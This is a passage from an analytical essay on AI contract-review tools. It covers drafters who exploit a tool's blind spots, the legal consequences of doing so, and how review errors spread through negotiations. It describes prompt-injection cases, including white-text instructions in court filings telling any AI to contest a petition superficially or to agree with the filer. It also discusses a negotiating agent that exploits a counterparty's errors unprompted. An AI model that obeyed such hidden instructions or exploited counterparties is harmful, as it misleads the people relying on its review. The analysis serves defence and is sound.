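| | Problem clauses | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon type | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All other types | 950 | 875 | 92% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

If suppliers draft without considering the tool, and their contracts resemble those in the test, the tool will miss 10% of problem clauses. It misses 50% of the uncommon type, so a supplier who deliberately chooses that type raises the miss rate from 10% to 50%, even though the tool and its advertised score have not changed.

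Improving the tool might not help. If its maker raised recall on every other clause type to 100%, overall recall would rise to 97.5%, but the supplier's chance of getting its clause past the tool would still be one in two. The 50% is also an average, so if the supplier has already found a clause that the hospital's tool does not flag, the tool's recall on that clause is zero, whatever the test results were.

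Real tests have the same weakness when they combine results for many kinds of clause into one score. *ContractEval* covers 41 categories of legal risk, and a tool can score well overall on a test like that while doing very poorly in a few categories. Tekin's classifier, for instance, missed every passage of one rare kind despite its high overall recall. Giving each category equal weight, as ContractScrub does, makes a weak category more noticeable in the total, but an average can still hide it. A buyer worried about exploitation should ask for the scores by category and look at the lowest.

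The drafter also wants a term worth having, so the category with the lowest score isn't necessarily the best target. If a tool often misses badly drafted notice provisions, the reviewing side may lose very little, while a modest weakness on termination fees could be expensive. The categories that need attention are those where recall is poor and large sums are at stake.

### What the drafter stands to gain

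Trap clauses and the economic study of them long predate AI contract-review tools. In *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, Rasmusen (2001) modelled a negotiation in which one party proposes an extra clause. The clause is either "sincere", meaning it benefits both sides, or "misleading", meaning it benefits only its author. The other party can accept it, reject it, or pay the cost of reading it carefully to find out which it is.

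If readers always accepted without reading, authors would always cheat. If readers always read, authors would never cheat, and reading would be a waste of money. One stable outcome is therefore a mixture in which readers check some clauses and authors sometimes cheat. The share of misleading clauses is then

cost of reading ÷ loss from a misleading clause

If careful reading costs £500 and a misleading clause would lose the reader £10,000, then 5% of the proposed clauses are misleading. A tool that cut the cost of reading to £50 would cut the share to 0.5%. (The model has another, gloomier outcome, in which readers reject every extra clause unread and nobody bothers to propose any.)

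This is a good argument for the tools, since drafters have less room to cheat when reading takes less effort. But Rasmusen's model assumes that a person who reads a clause always discovers what it is, and a drafter exploiting a tool is trying to prevent that discovery.

Suppose the fair version of a clause is worth £20,000 to the supplier, and the misleading version is worth £50,000 if it gets through and nothing if the hospital catches it. Ignoring drafting costs, Rasmusen's formula gives the lowest chance of detection that would deter the supplier:

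(£50,000 − £20,000) ÷ £50,000 = 60%

A tool that caught 90% of such clauses would be more than enough to deter cheating, but one that caught 50% would not. If a lawyer also reads the contract independently and catches 40% of what the weaker tool misses, the clause gets past both with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The hospital then catches it 70% of the time, which is enough to deter cheating.

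Real negotiations are kinder to the cheat, because they have more than one round. If the hospital strikes out the misleading clause, the supplier can usually apologise and propose the fair one, and so still get its £20,000. The attempt then risks only whatever discovery itself costs:

chance of passing both × extra profit − chance of being caught × cost of being caught = 0.3 × £30,000 − 0.7 × cost

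This is positive unless being caught costs the supplier more than about £13,000. Being caught with a visible term may cost almost nothing, because the hospital will probably take the clause for ordinary hard bargaining. Hidden content is likely to cost much more if discovered, and courts have already punished people who put hidden instructions in legal filings. The supplier therefore has a stronger incentive to use visible terms.

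### One sale, a long relationship and a standard form

A company that sells the hospital a single second-hand scanner has no renewal to lose. If the hospital catches it exploiting the contract-review tool, the worst commercial result is probably the loss of that sale, plus some damage to its reputation if the story spreads. But that one sale would have to justify all the effort of studying the tool. The temptation is therefore strongest in large one-off deals, such as the sale of a business.

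The scheduling supplier is in a different position because, if it earns £60,000 a year from the hospital, losing the next renewal would cost it far more than £13,000. Rasmusen adds that a party who slips in a misleading term may lose its good reputation when it tries to enforce it. The supplier can't profit from most such terms without revealing them to the customer. The risk to its reputation protects the hospital well in the middle of a relationship but less well at the end, when the supplier has little future business to protect. Terms about leaving, such as exit fees and the return of data, therefore need checking even when the supplier has behaved well for years.

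With a standard form, the drafter does the work once and uses it on everyone. A term worth £2 a year from each of three million customers brings in £6 million a year, which would pay for a great deal of testing, and no customer has much reason to fight over £2. But a published form has many potential readers, and a single journalist, regulator or consumer group can expose a term to all of them. Widespread use of AI could weaken that protection. If most customers rely on the same assistant, their reviews will tend to miss the same terms, and together will catch little more than one review would.

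### How firms may respond to automated readers

Law professors began thinking about this before most people had used a chatbot. *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, a 2022 article by Arbel and Becher, describes "smart readers", language models that could simplify a contract, adapt the explanation to the reader, interpret the terms and rank them against other firms' terms. Arbel and Becher were mostly hopeful, and thought such tools could do much to solve the problem that almost nobody reads consumer contracts.

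Arbel and Becher thought some firms might respond to the tools by offering better terms, because customers could compare them. According to Stacy-Ann Elvy's Jotwell review of their article, they thought this "term competition" could arise in some markets even if only some consumers used the tools. Other firms might manipulate the tools, which would make the tools' explanations and scores less reliable. In a shorter essay for The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, they called the legal system ill-equipped to detect or deter such manipulation.

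A firm could also treat customers differently without deceiving any software. It might guess who is likely to use a smart reader and shop around, then give those people good terms and everyone else worse ones. Testing the tool would find no problem, since every contract it reviewed would be fair. Arbel and Becher also worried that judges and policymakers might relax consumer protection too soon, assuming that people can now understand what they sign.

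These were predictions made when GPT-3 was the leading example of the technology. Hoffman's more recent essay, *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, credits Arbel and Becher with seeing early how AI could help consumers, but places the real contest after signature, when customers use AI to argue about refunds and claims. Firms can have an AI attack their own terms in advance. Hoffman guesses that they will make their grounds for refusing a claim vaguer, because a model can easily find flaws in an explicit rule but often lacks the facts to argue about what was "reasonable". He also expects them to make procedures stricter, with short deadlines and more required documents.

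If Hoffman is right, some firms will choose vague wording because software handles it poorly. That would be close to deliberate exploitation, but the contracts would contain the same phrases honest drafters have used for generations.

### Few documented cases in negotiations

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, note that there are few documented examples of prompt injection against contract-review tools in real use. All three work for Ivo, which sells such software and would have some commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, so their admission is more credible.

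Other fields have more cases. Mintz cites a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden content aimed at screening software. More than 90% of that content was material such as invented skills or copied job descriptions, not instructions to the software. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* lists further examples, including academic papers from researchers at 14 institutions. It also reports that Microsoft caught 31 companies trying to influence AI assistants through their websites.

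The résumé figure may not hold for contracts, because a job applicant may send out dozens of applications and lose little if one employer notices, whereas a supplier's lawyer has a licence and a client to protect. But as in these cases, the sender of a contract can expect software to read it. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, argues that in litigation the person most likely to put a party's document through AI is the solicitor on the other side. The argument applies even more strongly to negotiations, because the draft is written for the other side's lawyer.

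The small number of known cases may mean that exploitation is rare, or that it is hard to observe, particularly when the terms are visible. Hidden content leaves proof in the file, but a visible term chosen because a tool is likely to miss it looks like any other clause. Most commercial contracts are confidential, and a hospital that finds such a term will normally strike it out and carry on negotiating without learning why it was there.

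## Legal consequences for a drafter who exploits the other side's tool

Suppose the hospital signs the scheduling contract and finds out a year later that the supplier exploited the hospital's review tool. Whether the hospital can get out of the bad term depends mainly on whether the supplier concealed anything. A harsh clause in plain sight will normally bind the hospital. It has a much better chance of getting out of the term if the supplier left a change out of the redline, hid instructions in the file or knowingly accepted an error in the hospital's markup. The rules differ between countries, and courts developed most of them for human readers, so applying them to contract-review tools involves some guesswork.

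### A harsh clause in plain sight

In common-law countries, signing a document generally binds a person even if they have not read it. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to a clause in small print on the order form for a cigarette machine. She had not read the form, but nobody had misled her about it.

American courts call this rule the duty to read. *Is There a “Duty to Read”?* (Knapp, 2015) compares it with an injured party's "duty" to limit its losses. Neither is a duty in the usual sense. Nobody can sue the hospital for failing to read the contract, but the hospital cannot use that failure as an excuse. It would probably be no better off if it had left the reading to software than if it had left it to a careless clerk.

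The supplier's silence does not usually help the hospital either. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) reviewed the cases on this point in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about automated trading. In one of them, *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who believed they were old. The English judges held that the farmer could keep quiet even if he knew of this belief. The sale would fail only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats, since the two men would then have disagreed about the terms of the contract.

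The hospital could argue that it, too, was mistaken about the terms, because it thought the contract had no one-month liability cap. It would have to show that the supplier knew of the mistake. If the hospital's lawyer had written, "We are glad you have agreed to twelve months", the supplier's silence would be hard to defend. Usually, though, the supplier knows only that the hospital did not object, and a customer that had read and accepted the clause would not object either.

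Some courts refuse to enforce unconscionable bargains, but a hospital with its own lawyers is unlikely to qualify for this protection. In Singapore, a party has to show that the other side exploited a serious weakness, such as poverty and ignorance or a mental infirmity. American courts generally look for both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour the other side.

Legislation may help with particular terms. England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a limit on liability in a supplier's written standard terms to be reasonable, so the hospital could challenge the one-month cap. It would generally have no such argument against an exit fee. Otherwise the hospital bears the loss, unless it can recover it from a negligent lawyer.

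A consumer in the European Union is in a stronger position, because protection under Directive 93/13 does not depend on whether the consumer or an AI assistant read the term. A business that claims a term was individually negotiated must prove it, and courts must consider unfairness even if the consumer does not raise it. The business therefore usually bears the loss from an unfair term hidden in its standard form. However, if an AI assistant bargains over a clause for a consumer, the clause might count as individually negotiated and fall outside the Directive.

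### A change missing from the redline

Sending a redline implies that the unmarked text is unchanged. Suppose the supplier marks four changes but leaves another unmarked, and the unmarked one moves the hospital's first chance to leave from the third year to the fifth. The hospital's tool reviews only the marked changes, and the hospital signs.

The closest precedent is *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), decided by the Sixth Circuit, an American federal appeal court. John Hand, a lawyer, had lost his job at Dayton-Hudson. The company offered him $38,000 to give up all claims against it and handed him a document to sign. Hand retyped the document on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings and paragraphs, but added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. A company official signed it, and Hand later sued the company on both grounds.

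The court found that Hand had committed fraud by not disclosing the changes. It excused the company from the duty to read because that duty does not apply when "some stratagem, trick, or artifice" causes the failure to read. It then restored the company's version through reformation, which corrects a written contract to match the true agreement. Michigan law normally allowed reformation only if both sides had made the same mistake, but it made an exception when one side was mistaken and the other had committed fraud. That exception requires clear and convincing evidence that one party knew the document did not reflect the other's intention. Judge Wellford agreed with the result but doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to impose the company's version on Hand.

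The supplier would probably bear the loss from its unmarked change in the same way, even though the hospital might have found the change in seconds by comparing the two drafts. Dayton-Hudson's official could also have found Hand's changes by reading the release, and the court still excused the company. Nothing in the court's reasoning suggests that the trick would have been acceptable if a program, rather than the official, had missed the changes.

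An honest accident is harder to resolve. If the supplier's lawyer switched off change tracking by mistake, the supplier may sincerely think that the hospital saw the new date and accepted it. In that case there is no fraud, and the two sides did not make the same mistake. English and American law may still let the hospital rescind the whole contract because of an important false statement, even an innocent one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reformation*, an archived guidance page, describes rescission as the innocent party's alternative to reformation when the other side has committed fraud. A hospital that already runs its wards on the supplier's system would much rather have the date corrected than undo the contract.

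### Instructions hidden from human readers

Two courts punished people in 2026 for hiding instructions to AI in legal filings. The first ruling came on 12 May from the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará. According to Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, two lawyers had put white text on a white background in a petition, telling any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Galileu, an AI system that helps Brazilian labour judges draft decisions, detected the text and blocked it. The court fined the lawyers 84,000 reais (about $16,500), or 10% of the value of the case, and referred them to the bar association and the court's disciplinary authorities. It held that they breached their duty of good faith by inserting the command, whether or not it worked.

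Bush and Gray describe the court's system as the target of the instruction. But the defendant is normally the one who contests a petition, so the lawyers could at least as plausibly have meant the instruction for the opposing side's AI. That would make the case more like a negotiation, where the other party is the only reader to deceive.

The Connecticut Superior Court followed on 6 August in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, had put tiny white text in his filings telling any AI to agree with him. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader found the text after noticing odd white space in the paper copies. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's findings that Elliott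 hid text again after a warning, and once more on the morning of the hearing, which Elliott called a joke.

The judge did not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any decision. He punished the attempt by withdrawing Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott may continue the case, but he must bring paper documents to the clerk's office. Connecticut's new court rules on AI require people to check its output but do not mention manipulating its input. The judge relied instead on the duty of candour to the court and on a court's inherent power to protect its proceedings.

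Both rulings concern court filings, so we can only infer that hidden instructions in a draft contract would also have legal consequences. Parties to a lawsuit owe the court duties that a supplier does not owe a customer, and no judge supervises a negotiation. A more important difference is that contract law normally gives no remedy for an attempt that fails. Under the Michigan test for fraud in *Hand*, the victim must have relied on the deception and suffered a loss. The hospital has no claim under that test if its tool ignored the hidden instructions or its lawyer read the harsh clause anyway.

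The hospital would therefore need to show that the hidden instruction changed the tool's report. It could run the same version of the tool on the file with and without the hidden text. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should repeat each test many times. If the tool flagged the exit fee in 18 of 20 runs without the hidden text and in only 2 of 20 runs with it, the cause would be fairly clear.

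The supplier's best defence would be that the exit fee itself was in ordinary print on page 40. The hospital could reply, as Dayton-Hudson did, that it had been tricked into not reading the term. A court would probably prefer the hospital's argument, because an instruction that only software can read has hardly any innocent purpose. Judge Spader treated Elliott's concealment as evidence of malice, because Elliott could have made the same request in visible words. The supplier would then bear the loss. But if the parties had never agreed on a different fee, the court would have no earlier agreement to restore, and the hospital might have to choose between damages and undoing the contract.

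### A known error in the hospital's own markup

The hospital's tool may also make a mistake in the hospital's own redline. Suppose the two sides agree by email that the hospital can leave after the first year, but the tool's markup gives the fifth year. The hospital's lawyer sends it without noticing the error. The supplier's lawyer notices it, accepts all the changes and asks for a signature that afternoon.

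This is a mistake about a contract term, and the supplier knows of it. In Singapore, as its Court of Appeal explains, the contract is then void, meaning it never had legal effect. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as actual knowledge. If the supplier did not know but should have, a Singapore court may still cancel the contract, provided the supplier also behaved unconscionably. English courts are doubtful about this second rule, but they can correct the document if one side knowingly benefits from the other's drafting error. In *Thomas Bates v Wyndham's (Lingerie)* (1981), a landlord's lease left out the procedure for settling the rent if the parties could not agree. The tenant noticed and said nothing, and the Court of Appeal put the procedure back.

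The supplier would therefore probably bear the loss in the example, because the emails show what both sides had agreed and the supplier's haste suggests that it knew about the mistake. Without evidence that the supplier knew, the hospital would probably be bound by its own markup.

The hospital would also lose if the tool reported a term correctly but misstated its value. Suppose the tool's covering note says a cap of six months' fees is worth £300,000, when at £60,000 a year it is worth £30,000, and the supplier sees the note but keeps quiet. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee of one company settled a claim over a delayed ship using a date for the end of unloading that was wrong by eleven days. The other side had spotted the error and said nothing. The English High Court upheld the settlement because the date was only a reason for agreeing to it, not one of its terms.

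### Contracts made by software

If each side's software negotiates and accepts terms by itself, there may be no person who knows of an error when the contract is made. This problem arose in *Quoine v B2C2*. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its program offered to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin per ether if the list of other offers ran nearly empty. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine emptied the list and forced other customers' accounts to buy at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

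The majority of the Singapore judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. He did not need to have foreseen this particular fault. Quoine lost because the majority found that the programmer had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary on the case, reports that one judge, Lord Mance, dissented and would have allowed a court to set a contract aside based on what would be obvious to a reasonable person.

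On the majority's reasoning, a supplier could not avoid the legal consequences by keeping its staff out of the negotiation. If it instructed its AI agent to look for errors in customers' markups and accept them without comment, the instruction would be evidence that it meant to exploit the errors. The case is harder if the agent starts doing this without being told to. B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so the judges could trace its behaviour to a person's choices. A language model's behaviour is much harder to trace to anyone's choices.

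The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which countries can copy into their own legislation. It covers negotiation as well as the final agreement. Under Article 7, a system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and an unexpected result is not enough to change that. Article 8 makes an exception. One party may not rely on an action by the other's system if

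- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that it did not expect it.

In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that Article 8 is optional. Some who prepared it thought existing contract law was enough and a new rule might interfere with it. The parties can also agree to exclude the article.

Article 8 would do little for a hospital whose tool only advises its lawyer. The tool's failure to flag a clause is not an action on which the supplier relies, because the supplier never sees it. The article matters more if the hospital's software can accept a draft by itself, as Luminance's is meant to. Even then, a hospital whose supplier had warned it about missed clauses would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have expected an ordinary miss. It would have a better case if the other side had planted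 hidden instructions or had seen the software agree to something absurd.

Businesses can also set their own rules on such errors in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard wording for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

### What lawyers owe the other side

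Lawyers must be honest with the other side as well as loyal to their own client. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone while representing a client. Rule 8.4 forbids dishonesty, fraud and deceit in general. In England and Wales, solicitors must act with integrity and uphold public trust in the profession. Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026) stress in *Prompt Injection* that using an AI tool does not weaken these duties. The solicitors' code of conduct also forbids misleading others, by act or omission.

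None of this obliges the supplier's lawyer to point out a harsh clause that the hospital can read for itself. Sending a redline that the lawyer knows is incomplete is different, because it gives a false account of the changes. Hiding instructions to the hospital's software is also different.

In a 1986 informal opinion, the American Bar Association's ethics committee considered a case in which the other side's lawyer had accidentally left an agreed provision out of the final contract. The committee concluded that a lawyer who notices the error should contact the other lawyer to correct it, and does not need the client's permission. The same reasoning would cover the wrong exit date in the hospital's markup. It would apply less clearly to a foolish concession that the hospital's tool had proposed, because the parties had not agreed on anything different.

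These rules apply only to lawyers. A sales manager who sends the contract without involving a lawyer risks a lawsuit for fraud, as Bush and Gray point out, but cannot lose a licence to practise law.

### How far the law deters exploitation

Courts are slow to provide a remedy. Dayton-Hudson signed Hand's release in March 1982, and the appeal ended in October 1985. By then, a three-year scheduling contract would have expired. A lawsuit may also cost more than the term is worth, in which case the hospital will probably settle or put up with the term.

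Reformation is a weak deterrent even when a court grants it. Hand had already received the $38,000, and the court's correction of the release ended his claims, so apart from the cost of the lawsuit, the bargain was the same as if he had signed the original document honestly. A supplier that expects the same treatment therefore risks little more if the hospital discovers a misleading term after signing than if the hospital strikes it out beforehand. Damages or the loss of the whole contract would deter the supplier more. For a lawyer, a disciplinary referral like the one in Brazil may matter more than the fine.

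Proving intent is another obstacle. Hand admitted in a sworn statement that he had wanted to "turn the tables" on the company, but few drafters will admit their intent. The law is most likely to deter hidden text and unmarked changes, because the file itself is evidence of them.

If the clause is visible, even proof of intent might not be enough. Suppose the supplier has to disclose records in a lawsuit showing that it ran twelve versions of the exit fee through the hospital's brand of tool and chose the one that raised no flag. The hospital would call this a trick like the one that excused Dayton-Hudson. The supplier would answer that every word was true, in normal type and available for anyone to read. Under *Smith v Hughes*, the supplier could stay silent about what the hospital had missed unless it was guilty of deceit. A court would have to decide whether wording a clause to get past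 a machine is deceit when a person could have read it. The supplier has a good chance of winning that argument, and most customers would never see the records.

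## How a wrong prediction spreads through negotiations

Most errors in contract review involve no trickery by the other side, so the hospital will usually have to accept whatever its tool missed. An error can also affect far more than the clause where it began. It spreads when it shapes later decisions by people or tools that did not check it. For example, a wrong flag goes no further if the hospital's lawyer sees the mistake and dismisses it, but the error spreads if the lawyer turns the flag into a demand and the supplier and the finance director respond to that demand.

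Singhal and colleagues warned that a wrong prediction could spread through negotiations but did not trace a case of this happening. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from research on clauses that lawyers copied long before they had AI, and from experiments with language models.

### A missed liability term

Suppose the supplier's draft caps its liability at six months' fees, which the hospital's playbook allows. Under another clause, the supplier will not pay for any "Excluded Loss", which is defined on page 4 to include the cost of temporary staff. If the scheduling system fails, temporary staff will be the hospital's largest expense, so the cap is worth much less than it seems. The tool checks the cap against the playbook but does not connect it with the definition. Such provisions can be bad even when lawyers write them, and West (2024), a practitioner, considers "alien vomit"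 an apt metaphor for some "excluded loss" clauses.

The miss then travels as follows:

1. The lawyer asks the tool for a one-page summary for the finance director. The summary gives the cap as six months' fees, "within policy", and leaves out the exclusion.
2. The finance director approves the deal and, expecting the supplier to share the cost of a failure, decides not to insure against one.
3. The hospital's redline leaves page 4 alone, and the supplier treats the definition as agreed.
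4. When the next draft arrives, the tool compares it with the previous one and reviews only the changes. Page 4 has none.
5. Both sides sign.
6. A year later the hospital needs payroll software. Its lawyer takes the signed agreement, deletes the supplier's name and sends it out as the hospital's own template.

By now the hospital is offering the exclusion to companies that never asked for it. The tool made one mistake, and people then mostly acted sensibly on the information they had.

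A false statement would probably not have spread as far as this omission did. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of AI in court work, points out that nothing in a tool's output indicates what it left out. If the summary had given the wrong cap, the finance director could have checked it against the clause, but nothing in the summary would prompt the director to read page 4.

### A false alarm

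In the draft, the supplier also promises to repair faults "promptly, and in any case within four hours". The tool flags "promptly" as vague and misses the deadline that follows, much as Singhal and colleagues' classifier did with the password rule. The tool suggests changing "promptly" to "immediately", and the lawyer accepts the edit.

The supplier cannot promise immediate repairs. Its lawyer assumes that the hospital has had trouble with slow repairs, spends a week consulting engineers and offers a two-hour limit. In return, the supplier wants the hospital to give 120 days' notice before leaving instead of 60. The hospital agrees. It may get some use from the faster repairs, but nobody there had asked for them, and it has accepted a longer notice period and a later start to get them. The finance director may regard the two-hour limit as a success.

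National Law Review's *Tips For Working with Counterparties using AI Tools in Contract Negotiations* (2026) warns that AI may slow negotiations because it produces so much text so quickly. The article also questions whether any model has ever replied that a draft looks good enough.

Delay can erase much of a deal's value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for theoretically rational negotiators. The agents captured 95.4% of the possible gains if delay is ignored, and 66.2% if it is counted. The second figure depends on the paper's assumption about how much value is lost with each round.

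False alarms can also help missed problems spread. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of a tool that flags fifty immaterial points, making the three that matter easy to overlook. A lawyer who has just argued over a flagged word such as "promptly" has less time to check the rest of the contract.

### What lets an error travel

Wrong predictions spread partly through summaries, because the people who approve a contract often read only the summary. According to Mondaq, in-house teams forward AI summaries to their boards without the scrutiny they would give a junior lawyer's memo, because the software's work looks finished. This is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it fits what psychologists call automation bias.

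Negotiators are also reluctant to reopen points they have already agreed on. This is usually sensible, since deals would be hard to close if either side could reopen any clause at any time. But a lawyer who discovers the exclusion in the third round has to explain why the hospital let it pass twice, and the supplier may want something in return for removing it.

Once the contract is signed, the exclusion is harder to remove because it is now a precedent. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed people in the market for leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. Negotiators there often can't put a price on a small change to a term, so they argue from what earlier deals contained. Whoever wants something materially different from an earlier deal has to persuade the other side. At renewal, the hospital would have to justify deleting a definition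 it had accepted without ever making a decision about it.

Software can build the same mistake into a playbook. Contracts 365, a supplier, says in a press release that its product turns departures from standard clauses into searchable data customers can use to refine their policies. If forty signed contracts contain the staffing exclusion, such data could make it look like a term the hospital normally accepts. A record of signed terms does not show whether the hospital accepted a clause in return for a good price or failed to notice it. Some products record the reasons for decisions, but they cannot record a reason for accepting a clause that nobody noticed.

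The next tool may learn from those contracts. In TechRadar's *What happens when AI negotiates with AI?*, a Luminance executive describes a demonstration in which two copies of the company's software negotiated a confidentiality agreement. Each copy used information from one side's past contracts. Any mistakes in those contracts could have passed into the negotiation along with that side's real preferences.

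### Two hundred contracts

Suppose the hospital reviews 200 contracts with five problem clauses each, and its tool has a recall of 90%. The number of misses is

200 × 5 × (1 − 0.90) = 100

If the misses fall at random, the chance that a contract has at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, so about 82 of the 200 contracts would contain a problem the tool missed. If the tool's precision is 75%, it also raises 300 false alarms alongside its 900 correct flags, and each false alarm could become a needless demand.

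The 100 misses are scattered. One contract has a bad renewal date, another has an expensive exit fee, and most of the resulting losses will come at different times.

Now suppose the hospital also copies the staffing exclusion from its template into all 200 contracts. The wording is the same each time, so if the tool misses the exclusion once, it will probably miss it nearly every time. If it misses all 200 copies, total misses rise from 100 to 300. Recall falls to 900 out of 1,200, or 75%, although the tool is no worse than before.

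Because the exclusion has been copied into many contracts, a single event can also trigger it in many of them at once. If an attack on a shared cloud provider disables dozens of suppliers in the same week, the hospital will face the same exclusion in every claim.

However, a copied error is easier to correct in later contracts, because one change to the template fixes them all, whereas somebody has to find the 100 scattered misses one at a time. The hospital still needs each supplier's consent to change the 200 contracts already signed.

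### Clauses that lawyers copied before AI

The best-studied copied clause is the *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on an equal footing") in government bonds, which promises that a bond will rank equally with certain other debts of the country that issued it. A minor Belgian court judgment suggested that lawyers should amend or remove the clause. Gulati and Scott (2012), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, found that more than 90% of the contracts issued afterwards made no attempt to clarify it. According to a review on Jotwell, most of the practitioners who drafted these contracts could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning.

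The book's title comes from a lawyer quoted in its first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*. The lawyer's firm had paid for a computer program into which a junior associate entered the type of issuer, the type of deal and the side the firm represented. The program then produced a standard contract, and the whole job took three and a half minutes. Gulati and Scott argue that nobody had much reason to rethink a standard clause because big firms were under pressure to handle many transactions.

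The clause eventually became very expensive for Argentina, which had stopped paying some of its creditors. In decisions beginning in 2011, New York courts held that the clause barred the country from paying the creditors who had accepted reduced terms unless it also paid those who had refused. Nearly half of the bonds issued in the 2000s used language that worked the same way, according to Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012). Yet Choi, Gulati and Scott's *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (2017) found that meaningful revisions did not begin to appear until late 2014. In the meantime, issuers sold trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause.

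Choi, Gulati and Scott call a clause like this a "contractual black hole". Lawyers copy it by rote until it has lost most of its meaning. Other lawyers add small variations, which also get copied, and someone can later exploit one of them in court. A language model that rewords a clause slightly in each contract could produce such variations much faster.

The history of the clause is only partial evidence about what happens when lawyers miss a clause, because the New York rulings were famous in the market. Most of these lawyers would have learned nothing new from a tool that flagged the clause in 2012, since they already knew about it but lacked a sufficient reason to change it.

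Standard contracts can also be slow to address new risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely addressed AI-specific risks.

### Similar models on both sides

If AI writes the first draft, it may put an error in the contract before anyone starts to negotiate. For *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models write almost 9,000 clauses. Three AI models then graded each clause by its worst fault. They rated 23.9% ready to use and 22.9% problematic or potentially unenforceable. One typical failure was a cap on the provider's liability with no exceptions for fraud, breaches of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. The researchers designed their prompts around 34 kinds of failure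 and used strict grading, so a leading model would probably do much better on ordinary work.

A reviewing tool might notice that the exceptions are missing, unless it has the same weakness as the model that wrote the clause. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built the models.

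*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far models fail on the same forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. Suppose two contract-review tools each miss 10% of problem clauses. The share that both miss is

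0.10² + correlation × 0.10 × 0.90

Out of 1,000 problem clauses, both tools would miss the same 10 if their errors were unrelated, about 46 if the correlation between their errors were 0.40, and about 71 if it were 0.68. The correlation may be higher or lower for contract review than for forecasting, but a second tool built on the same model is a much weaker check than its separate brand name suggests.

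Adding many more tools may also help less than expected. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

Two models can complement each other on one kind of work and fail together on another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models made closely related errors on 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), however, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats the number of providers as a poor measure of independence.

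Better models may not solve this. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. If that is right, future tools will miss fewer clauses, but a second tool will catch a smaller proportion of what the first one misses.

Arbel and Hoffman found that models tend to expect the usual term where a contract has an unusual one. If the hospital's tool and the supplier's tool both misread an ambiguous renewal clause in this way, neither side will raise the issue during negotiation. They may discover the other meaning only when one of them tries to end the contract.

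### Negotiation between AI agents

When AI agents negotiate for both sides, people have fewer chances to notice an error before it becomes part of the deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that major multinational organisations have begun to use such agents at scale.

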